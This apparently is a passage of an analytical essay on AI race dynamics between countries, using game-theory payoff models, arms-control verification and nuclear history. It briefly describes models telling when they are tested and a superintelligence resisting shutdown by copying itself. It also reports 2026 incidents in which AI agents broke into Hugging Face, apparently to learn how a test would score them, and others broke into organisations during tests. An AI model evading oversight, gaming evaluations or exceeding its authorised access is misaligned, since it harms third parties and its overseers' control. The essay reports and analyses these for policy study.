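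The laggard in this example takes into account all the harm a catastrophe would do to the country, so it isn't gambling for resurrection. A ruler who also expected to lose office unless he caught up would have a further reason to race. Roussel and colleagues find that the laggard pauses too if the potential catastrophe is bad enough, and that both sides are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level. If the side that is ahead pauses long enough to lose its advantage, it could therefore increase the danger by making both sides more tempted to cut corners.

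Competitors that are far behind often give up. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in a 1983 model of patent races that a follower drops out if it has no prospect of overtaking the leader. Weightlifting offers unusually clear evidence of how rank affects risk-taking, because lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found in 2012 that lifters just behind the leaders took greater risks, but those much further down were more cautious. If states behave similarly, a close second in AI is more likely to gamble than a country with no realistic chance of catching up.

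Anthropic no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead, which fits the idea that restraint is easier for whoever is ahead. The United States and China fit the Subversion case badly, because American developers have done most of the rushing despite being ahead, while China is behind and has shown no public sign of a crash program to build superintelligence.

One reason may be that a country that is behind in AI can copy the leader, an option these models omit. A country that can reproduce a rival's advance within months has less need to gamble, and it can let the rival discover which methods are dangerous. Copying would help less if developers learned to keep their methods secret, or if the leader paused and left nothing new to copy.

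## Deliberate aggression and shared accident risk

A ruler who invades a neighbor intends harm and expects resistance, while a company that skips a month of safety tests hopes nothing will go wrong. If something does, the harm may reach the company, its rivals and people in countries with no AI industry. Shared accident risk is the chance of such an unintended catastrophe. Research on war measures how readily leaders use force, but the leaders quickest to use force may not be the most willing to risk an accident.

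### Whether aggressive leaders are also careless

In 2002, the psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz compared people's attitudes to financial, physical and other risks, and found that few people were consistently bold or cautious. Much of the variation came from how dangerous people thought each activity was, rather than how much they minded danger.

A leader willing to start a war may still not want to risk destroying the world by accident. Adolf Hitler may be an extreme example. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that in 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that scientists could control a nuclear chain reaction. According to Speer, Hitler disliked the thought that the planet he meant to rule might burn up. Speer's memoirs are often unreliable, but it is plausible that Hitler felt this way.

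Competition can also lead cautious people to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. They also reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The volunteers were not putting a country at risk, so the experiment is better evidence of how rivalry affects choices than of how a president would behave.

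Domestic checks may also matter less for the worst accidents. Even a ruler who could lose an army without being punished has a personal reason to fear an accident that would kill everyone, including him. But if an accident ruined one distant city, an unchecked ruler might survive it and stay in power despite public anger. Regime type should therefore matter more for medium-sized accidents than for the largest, provided the ruler believes the largest could happen.

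### A race that both sides could lose

Suppose two countries are competing for a prize worth 1, and each would lose C in a catastrophe. If both pause, each wins half the time and there is no risk of catastrophe. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If both race, each wins half the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. The winner gets the prize only if there is no catastrophe.

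A country that races alone therefore expects 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1C, or 0.72 − 0.1C. The other results follow in the same way.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0.5 | 0.18 − 0.1C |
| Country races | 0.72 − 0.1C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.72 − 0.1C is more than 0.5, which is true when C is below 2.2. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.425 − 0.15C is more than 0.18 − 0.1C, which is true when C is below 4.9.

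When C is below 2.2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each races whatever the other does, and both do worse than if they had both paused. When C is 1, for example, each country gets 0.275 from racing but would get 0.5 if both paused.

When C is between 2.2 and 4.9, each country does better by matching what the other does. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the result depends on what each country expects the other to do. When C is 3, a country does better by racing if it thinks its rival is more than about 46 percent likely to race. When C is 4, that threshold rises to 80 percent. Above 4.9, a country does better by pausing even if its rival races.

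Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that supporters of racing wrongly assume a prisoner's dilemma. They think these supporters underestimate the dangers, may overestimate the prize, and overlook that racing makes a rival more likely to race. This last point matters most in the middle range, where a country that starts racing out of mistaken suspicion can give its rival a good reason to follow.

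The two thresholds also depend on whether leaders believe in the danger. Suppose a skeptical president thinks the true risks are a tenth as large, 1 percent for a lone racer and 1.5 percent if both race. He will race against a pausing rival unless C is above 29, and against a racing one unless C is above about 59. If C is 6, the skeptic will race and a leader who accepts the original figures will pause, whatever the other does, so both countries face the 10 percent risk from a lone racer.

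*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for a bleaker conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. Coming second is so bad for them that they rush, and the shared catastrophe doesn't affect the comparison between acting and waiting. The example above gives a similar result if the risk is 10 percent whether one country races or both do. A country facing a racing rival then gets 0.45 − 0.1C by racing and 0.18 − 0.1C by pausing. It races at any value of C, because pausing wouldn't reduce the danger. Even then, two countries that trusted each other could both pause if C was above 2.2.

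### How careful competitors choose to be

In the example, a country either races or pauses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how careful to be. A team's safety level runs from 0 to 1 and is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

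Each team draws its capability at random from a range that starts at zero. If the range is wide, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, so teams take more care. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for teams at full enmity whose capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
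| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. When all the teams know every team's position in the race, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, so a lead of 0.5 at full enmity (e = 1) means a 50% chance of disaster.

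Halving enmity lowers the two higher figures for two teams from 33 to 19 percent and from 42 to 23 percent. In this model, hating a rival less has the same effect as fearing a disaster more, because a team cares only about how much worse a disaster would be than losing. Two leaders who feared an accident equally could therefore still behave differently if one hated the rival more. In the earlier example, full enmity corresponds to C = 0 and half enmity to C = 1.

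### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, presents a model in which safety spending can backfire through an effect they call risk compensation. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, this effect can cancel part of a safety improvement or even reverse it.

The two-country example shows how a reversal could happen. Suppose C is 3 and both countries are pausing. Researchers then cut the risk of racing by two-fifths, to 6 percent if one country races and 9 percent if both do. Racing alone is now worth 0.572, more than the 0.5 from pausing, and racing is also better than pausing if the rival races, so both countries start to race. The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 9 percent, and each country's expected result falls from 0.5 to 0.185.

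If the countries had already been racing, the same research would have lowered the risk from 15 percent to 9. AI companies already release dangerous models, so safety research probably still helps with the systems they have now. Risk compensation is a greater worry for safety research that would make a government comfortable doing something it now refuses to do, such as letting AI launch weapons.

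The model also covers gambles by countries that are behind. When rivals are very hostile and the trailing country is fairly capable, the shared risk falls if that country catches up.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. They use the term decisiveness for how reliably a small lead produces victory. If two states differ in performance by d and decisiveness is m, the better one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time when m is 5 and 88 percent of the time when m is 20.

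More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to help a state win. Information about a rival's capability can reduce or increase the danger, since states that discover a large gap compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in very decisive races, above a decisiveness of about 6 in their main example. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that races are safest when states don't even know their own capability.

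If the loser could cause a disaster too, perhaps by running its own tests before the race ends, each state would take less care, since its precautions would protect it from only part of the danger.

AI developers publish test scores and sell their models, so they have a fair idea of their rivals' progress. Whether this makes the race more dangerous depends on how decisive a lead would be. If developers can copy one another within months, a small lead isn't worth much, and knowing where their rivals stand should calm them. If the first country to build self-improving AI could keep its advantage, the same knowledge would be dangerous.

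Secrecy also causes problems once competitors have agreed to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race indefinitely when risk is low and do not race when it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Not knowing a rival's capabilities may stop a competitor from cutting corners in a single race, but it also prevents the competitor from confirming that the rival is still going slowly.

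### Four outcomes for two superpowers

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Their model has four main variables: how far ahead one state is, how much it gains by winning, how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain the technology is. Each state either pauses, which removes the danger, or races, which leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins.

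| Outcome | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Each fears catastrophe more than defeat |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each will pause if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Only the laggard thinks the gamble is worth it |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than catastrophe |

A state will join a rival's pause if the cost of catastrophe is at least

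C = (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and p is the rival's chance of winning if both follow the same policy. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. A second formula gives the value of C above which a state will pause even if its rival races, which is about 8.9. Doubling σ lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident of winning by racing.

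The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. Experts could be badly wrong about a technology nobody has built, and a lower figure would make racing more attractive. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe, which makes pausing look better than it may be.

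Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have taken the danger more seriously since 2023, citing open letters, summits and new safety institutes. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed, since company executives endorsed slower development that September but the American president rejected it. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a ruling party facing an election may act against its country's long-term interest.

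### Why a leader might not believe in the danger

Rendall and colleagues warn that racing could cause people to lose control of AI altogether. Developers reward a model for what it does, but they can't see exactly why. A model that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere, and today's best models can often tell when people are testing them. A superintelligence with aims of its own would have reason to stop people from switching it off, perhaps by spreading copies of itself or persuading people to help.

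A race would make an accident more likely. Developers would have less time to work out how to prevent one and would put less money and staff into trying, and secrecy would keep outsiders from checking the work. Developers might also loosen restraints that slowed their systems down.

The political scientist James Fearon objects that it is hard to say anything constructive about superintelligence, because it is by definition something we can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and biological weapons still turned out to be a real danger. They are right that a strange threat isn't necessarily unlikely, but their reply doesn't show how likely this one is. They quote another researcher's conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

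A president who has never seen a superintelligence may well dismiss the danger as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues point out that this could make war less likely, since he would have little reason to bomb a rival's laboratory. But he would also have little reason to slow work at his own, so his disbelief could make him more reckless.

Even if most developers are careful, the least cautious one may decide what happens. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent.

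Some leaders may believe the danger is real and accept it anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader who thought that way would set C at zero, so warnings about accidents would not stop him from racing.

### How scientists handled the risk of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues in Berkeley, California, that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air or the oceans. He feared that the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release more heat, which would spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon found errors in Teller's assumptions, but scientists kept raising the question.

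Such a fire could spread only if the hot nitrogen gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation. Teller and two colleagues calculated that the losses would always be larger, even under assumptions that favored a fire. In their written report, dated August 1946, a year after the first test, they still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental evidence behind it.

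Arthur Compton, who ran part of the bomb project, later said that the scientists had agreed to stop if the chance of disaster was more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed that account. If Compton was right, the scientists' limit was far below the 10 or 15 percent risk in the models of AI racing.

How they decided is less reassuring. The United States was a democracy, but its voters and nearly all of its legislators did not know about the project, and nobody consulted the rest of the world. The original reason for haste was also gone by the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, because Germany had surrendered in May.

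The scientists were right about the atmosphere, but American weapons designers badly underestimated the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. They expected it to release energy equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. AI developers who set a limit on acceptable risk still depend on a calculation that could be wrong.

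### Accidents in democracies and dictatorships

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied how well the American military controlled its nuclear weapons. He expected to find that careful organizations could prevent serious accidents, but the records held many dangerous close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty alarm system then sent pilots to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them from taking off.

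Sagan argued that complicated systems fail in ways their designers can't foresee, and that extra safety devices can introduce new ways to fail. He also found that military organizations had reasons to hide their mistakes, even from themselves. Elected civilians were in charge of these organizations, so democracy doesn't guarantee that a dangerous technology will be handled safely.

Soviet secrecy made the Chernobyl accident worse for people nearby and kept other countries from protecting themselves. The reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986. Officials began evacuating Pripyat, the nearest city, about 36 hours later. The Soviet government announced the accident only on April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation and Sweden asked where it came from. The May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until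 May 14.

Democratic governments have also hidden facts about nuclear accidents. A reactor at Windscale in northern England caught fire in October 1957, while Britain was hurrying to make material for a hydrogen bomb. The government banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, so the public knew something had happened. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report because he feared that publishing it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The public didn't see the report until 1988.

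No systematic comparison of nuclear or AI accidents by regime type appears to exist, so the best evidence comes from other dangers. The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that democracies lose fewer people to natural disasters, even though they are struck as often as other countries. Governments can reduce deaths from earthquakes by enforcing building codes and sending help.

Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied accountability more directly. They reported in 2015 that workers in politically connected Chinese companies died on the job at two to three times the rate of workers in other companies. The gap was smaller in provinces where officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion. An autocracy can therefore reduce accidents if someone powerful holds officials accountable for them. Neither study separates personalist rulers from other autocrats.

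Emery-Xu and colleagues include regime type in one extension of their model. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, since research on war suggests that democracies take more care to avoid casualties. In the model, races with more autocracies are more dangerous, partly because a democracy takes less care when its rival is an autocracy. This result follows from the assumption and isn't evidence for it.

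### How developers responded to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the incident in August and judged that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how a test would score them. The race to build the most capable model harmed Hugging Face even though it wasn't competing with OpenAI in that race.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Sweden had likewise detected the Chernobyl accident in 1986 before the Soviet Union disclosed it. But Soviet officials had hidden an accident they knew about, whereas OpenAI apparently didn't know what its own systems had done. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, some as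 early as April.

Both companies then behaved better than we would expect from ruthless competitors. They published accounts of what had happened and paused some of their work, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the break-in. Its response is consistent with wanting both to avoid accidents and to keep its place in the race.

These incidents caused limited harm that people could see and repair, so the companies had a chance to learn from them, which they would not have after a catastrophe. Small accidents might make leaders more cautious by giving them evidence of a danger they had doubted. But a run of harmless ones could also persuade them that they can always recover.

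### Wars that nobody wanted

The contrast between war and accident is one of degree, because wars can begin by mistake and a nuclear war would kill people far from the fighting. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests and starve more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

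Leaders in a nuclear crisis may also raise the chance of disaster on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling described threats that "leave something to chance". Neither side would choose a nuclear war, but each lets the danger grow, hoping the other will back down first. Such a leader accepts a shared accident risk to win a prize, much like the racer in the two-country example. But he may want the other side to see the danger, while an AI developer usually tries to convince everyone that there isn't any.

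Researchers can't tell from their records of military disputes which leaders are most willing to risk an unwanted war, because the records don't measure how large a risk each leader accepted.

The Cuban missile crisis suggests that domestic checks don't always stop leaders from risking a disaster that would hit both sides. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy answered to voters, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev answered to colleagues, who removed him two years later and counted the humiliation over Cuba among their complaints.

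## Whether AI races leave room for a negotiated settlement

Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with a bargain. The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, the United States promised not to invade the island, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders preferred these terms to war. Governments racing toward dangerous AI might also do better with a settlement, but some of the problems that prevent settlements before wars could prevent this one too.

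### The bargaining range

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins with the puzzle of why two countries fight over a territory when they could agree beforehand on the division they would end up with, and avoid the deaths and expense. Because war brings those losses, some settlement should suit both sides better than fighting. The bargaining range is the set of all such settlements.

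Suppose countries A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A gains from any settlement that gives it more than 0.50, and B gains from any settlement that gives it more than 0.25, leaving less than 0.75 for A. Both countries therefore do better than war if A gets between 0.50 and 0.75. This range is 0.25 wide, which equals the combined cost of the war.

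A ruler whom nobody can punish may feel little of that cost. If A's ruler felt only a fifth of it, he would refuse any share below 0.58, but shares between 0.58 and 0.75 would still suit both sides. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli showed in 2007 that this range can disappear if a leader's share of the gains from war is large enough compared with his share of the costs.

### Why countries fight anyway

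Fearon explained many wars by the information each side hides from the other. Suppose A thinks it would win a war 60 percent of the time, but B thinks A would win only 30 percent of the time. Each also expects losses from fighting, equal to 10 percent of the value of what they are disputing for A and 15 percent for B. A therefore demands at least 50 percent, and B will concede at most 45 percent, so they can't agree. They could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a larger share. A country may also hide a real strength, such as a new weapon, because an enemy that knew about it could prepare.

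Even countries that agree on the odds may fail to reach a settlement because at least one side could gain by breaking it later, which is called a commitment problem. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), emphasized large, rapid shifts in power as a cause. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year for five years, and A's chance of winning a war will fall from 60 percent this year to 20 percent from next year on. A war this year would settle the division for all five years. With the same yearly costs as before, it would be worth 0.50 a year to A, or 2.5 in total.

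Even if B gave A the whole prize this year, from next year on B would concede at most 0.35 a year (0.20 + 0.15) to avoid a war, so peace is worth no more than 1 + 4 × 0.35 = 2.4 to A. A therefore attacks while it is still strong. B would promise larger shares in later years, but A knows that B would have no reason to keep that promise.

Some prizes also seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because countries can usually compensate the loser in some other way. Powell added that they could draw lots. If A had a 60 percent chance in the draw, each side would be as likely to get the prize as in a war, without the losses from fighting. But the loser might reject the result and fight anyway, which is another commitment problem.

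### The same arithmetic for an AI race

An AI race can leave a similar range if it risks a catastrophe that would hurt both sides. If A still has a 60 percent chance of winning, but racing carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1 and nobody gets the prize, then racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 to A and 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.12 to B. Any share for A between 0.28 and 0.88 is better for both countries than racing. In practice, a share might be chips, access to models, revenue or votes in a joint project.

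This range is more than twice as wide as the range in the war example, so overconfidence is less likely to close it. In the war example, A and B cannot agree if their estimates of A's chances differ by more than 25 percentage points. In this race, the estimates would have to differ by more than 75 points. But if both countries thought the risk of catastrophe was only 2 percent, a disagreement of about 6 points would be enough to prevent agreement.

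If neither country believes in the danger and racing costs nothing, racing is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. The range then shrinks to one settlement, in which A gets 0.60, and neither country prefers it to racing. The table also covers the case where only one country believes in the danger, and the case where racing earns each country 0.1 in profits that it would lose under a settlement.

| Who believes in the 20% risk | Shares for A that both accept, no lost profits | Shares for A that both accept, each losing 0.1 in profits |
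|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.28 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
| Only A | 0.28 to 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Only B | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Neither | 0.60 only | None |

A deal is still possible if only one country is worried, but that country has to offer concessions to get it. Each government therefore has a reason to look less worried than it is, much as countries exaggerate their strength before a war. A president might publicly dismiss warnings that he privately takes seriously, and his rival might conclude that the president sees nothing to negotiate.

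Profits narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept in every row of the table, and eliminate it when both sides are skeptics. A settlement that restricted only the most dangerous work could preserve most of those profits, but inspectors would need a way to identify that work.

### What could still prevent a deal

Rivals in an AI race have good reasons to hide their progress. A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a government that revealed a secret lead would encourage its rivals to hurry or to steal the model. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are to AGI. She suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself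 is dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. Competition also gives developers a reason to keep secrets, so a race that is both fast and open may be hard to achieve.

Sudden shifts in power would be a greater obstacle to a settlement if superintelligence gave its first owner lasting control. The country ahead might promise to share the benefits after it won, but nobody could then force it to keep that promise, so its rival would want something valuable beforehand or a share of control over the project. If the lead never became permanent, the country behind could keep bargaining, and this problem would be much smaller.

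Leaders may also think that only one country can control superintelligence. In principle, two governments could share control through a joint project in which either could stop the system but neither could use it alone. Each would still have to trust that the other's engineers hadn't hidden a way around the arrangement.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would restrain OpenAI or DeepSeek only if each government made its own companies comply. Washington has so far restricted the use of models but not their training. Developers in other countries might also use a pause to catch up, so the two governments might have to include others in the agreement.

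### Inspections that reveal too much

Most of these obstacles would matter less if each side could check what the other was doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why this is difficult. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promises, but what they reveal may also help an enemy attack it. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the countries keep arming even though both would gain from stopping.

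One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. The United Nations required Saddam Hussein to give up his chemical, biological and nuclear programs. To verify that he had, its inspectors wanted to enter sites that his security forces used. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of the security forces' buildings, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those forces. Saddam had reason to fear that inspections would expose him to foreign attack and to enemies at home.

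Coe and Vaynman also studied the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. They estimated that their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

AI may be harder to inspect than most weapons. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can often recognize nuclear facilities, which serve a fairly narrow industry, but civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, and countries use AI throughout their armed forces and economies. To verify that nobody was breaking a limit on AI, inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets.

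Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI recognizable, rather than limit AI as a whole. Members would agree on standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies could have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems, help pay for compliance and exclude non-members from valuable markets.

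Their cartel would do more to control the military use of AI than to slow its development. A civilian model could still become dangerous, as GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computer systems shows. The cartel would also need Chinese members, or Beijing might see it as another attempt to preserve an American lead.

The United States has the beginnings of an agreement between government and industry, though not of Vaynman and Volpe's cartel. In December 2026, Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported deadlines for an accord that six American companies had signed with the White House. The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to agree on minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The accord is voluntary and includes no Chinese company.

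### Checking limits on AI computing

Researchers working on verification hope to check how countries use AI chips without seeing the models. Arms control offers an encouraging precedent. Under a 1987 treaty that banned certain missiles, American inspectors worked for years at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. They could X-ray part of a missile's container as it left, which let them tell a permitted missile from a banned one without seeing how the factory built it.

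Yonadav Shavit proposed a comparable system for AI in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of each large training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

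Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a developer used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden training run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that inspectors know about all the chips and that the developer can't falsify what the chips recorded.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether countries are complying with an agreement. Some use security features inside AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If several methods were used together, a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat without being caught. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

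A check on computing could reveal whether a training run was too large without revealing the model, which weakens the claim that AI is impossible to inspect. But inspectors would learn where a country's data centers were, which would help an enemy plan an attack on them. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. Computing limits look most workable for a ban on very large training runs and least workable for rules on how an army uses a finished model.

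### Whether a rival would cheat

Opponents of an AI agreement often argue that China would sign it and race in secret, and they have a serious precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then greatly expanded its secret program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the program in 1992.

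The AI example can show how reliable inspections would have to be. Suppose A and B both believe the danger is real and agree that A will get 0.60 and B 0.40. If B races in secret while A holds back, B has an 80 percent chance of getting the whole prize and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Undetected cheating is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 to B. If A discovers the project in time, both race and B gets only 0.12. B therefore does better by keeping its word if the chance of discovery is above about 42 percent.

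If B doesn't believe in the danger, successful cheating is worth 1, and discovery only returns it to the race, which it values at 0.40, the same as the deal. B then loses nothing by trying, so it will cheat unless discovery is certain. If A raised B's share to 0.60, even a skeptical B would keep its word as long as the chance of discovery was above two-thirds. A deal with a skeptic is therefore possible, but A has to offer a larger share and the inspections have to be better than they would for a B that believed in the danger.

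In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make, and argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

If both assumptions are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this risk only if its rival didn't understand the danger, couldn't detect the project, or believed it could still win the race. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy the country that built it, if its builders lost control of it. And if they kept control, they might become too powerful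 for democratic institutions to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same, as in the middle range of the pause game. Inspections could build that trust. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, which would keep it out of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

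They may be right about a large, separate government project. But companies currently develop the most capable models as commercial products, in data centers that also serve ordinary customers. If superintelligence grows out of these models, inspectors will struggle to tell where civilian work ends, and Vaynman and Volpe's description will fit better.

Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power also applies more to democracies than to personalist rulers. A democracy would lose the system of government it was trying to defend. A personalist ruler might welcome a technology that gave him more power, provided he was sure that he, not his engineers, would control it. He would then have one less reason to prefer an agreement.

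### Sharing knowledge with the country behind

The leading country could try to pay its rival to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why such a deal might fail. If the leader pays in installments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the rival to threaten it. If it pays everything at once, the rival can take the money and keep racing. Both sides can foresee these problems, so they may never make the deal.

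They propose that the leader share some of its discoveries instead. In return, the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. Because the laggard keeps learning, it can still resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. The leader shares only technology it has already tested, so the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. Neither country wastes money on discoveries the other has already made.

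In Stafford and Trager's model, whether the leader and a laggard can reach a deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. When ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade a laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances are valuable and coming first matters a great deal, the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. In some cases, a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large.

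The pact can survive imperfect inspections because a leader that hides a discovery often has to give up the profit from selling products based on it. The countries would still need to define how much knowledge the leader had to share. Stafford and Trager suggest handing over all research up to a certain date, or releasing particular discoveries on a schedule.

Stafford and Trager model the pact on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. They think this help was one reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine stopped pursuing nuclear weapons or gave up the ones they had. But critics have long worried that the help also spread knowledge useful for making bombs. Sharing AI research would carry a greater risk of spreading dangerous knowledge, because the same methods often improve both safe and dangerous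 systems.

The leader in an AI race could offer to share technology with a laggard that agrees to hold back. American chip controls do nearly the opposite, since they restrict what rivals can obtain. The more a laggard can learn by copying released models, the less the leader has to offer. Safety methods might be the best thing to share first, although developers may take more risks once they have them, which could undo some of the benefit.

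### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

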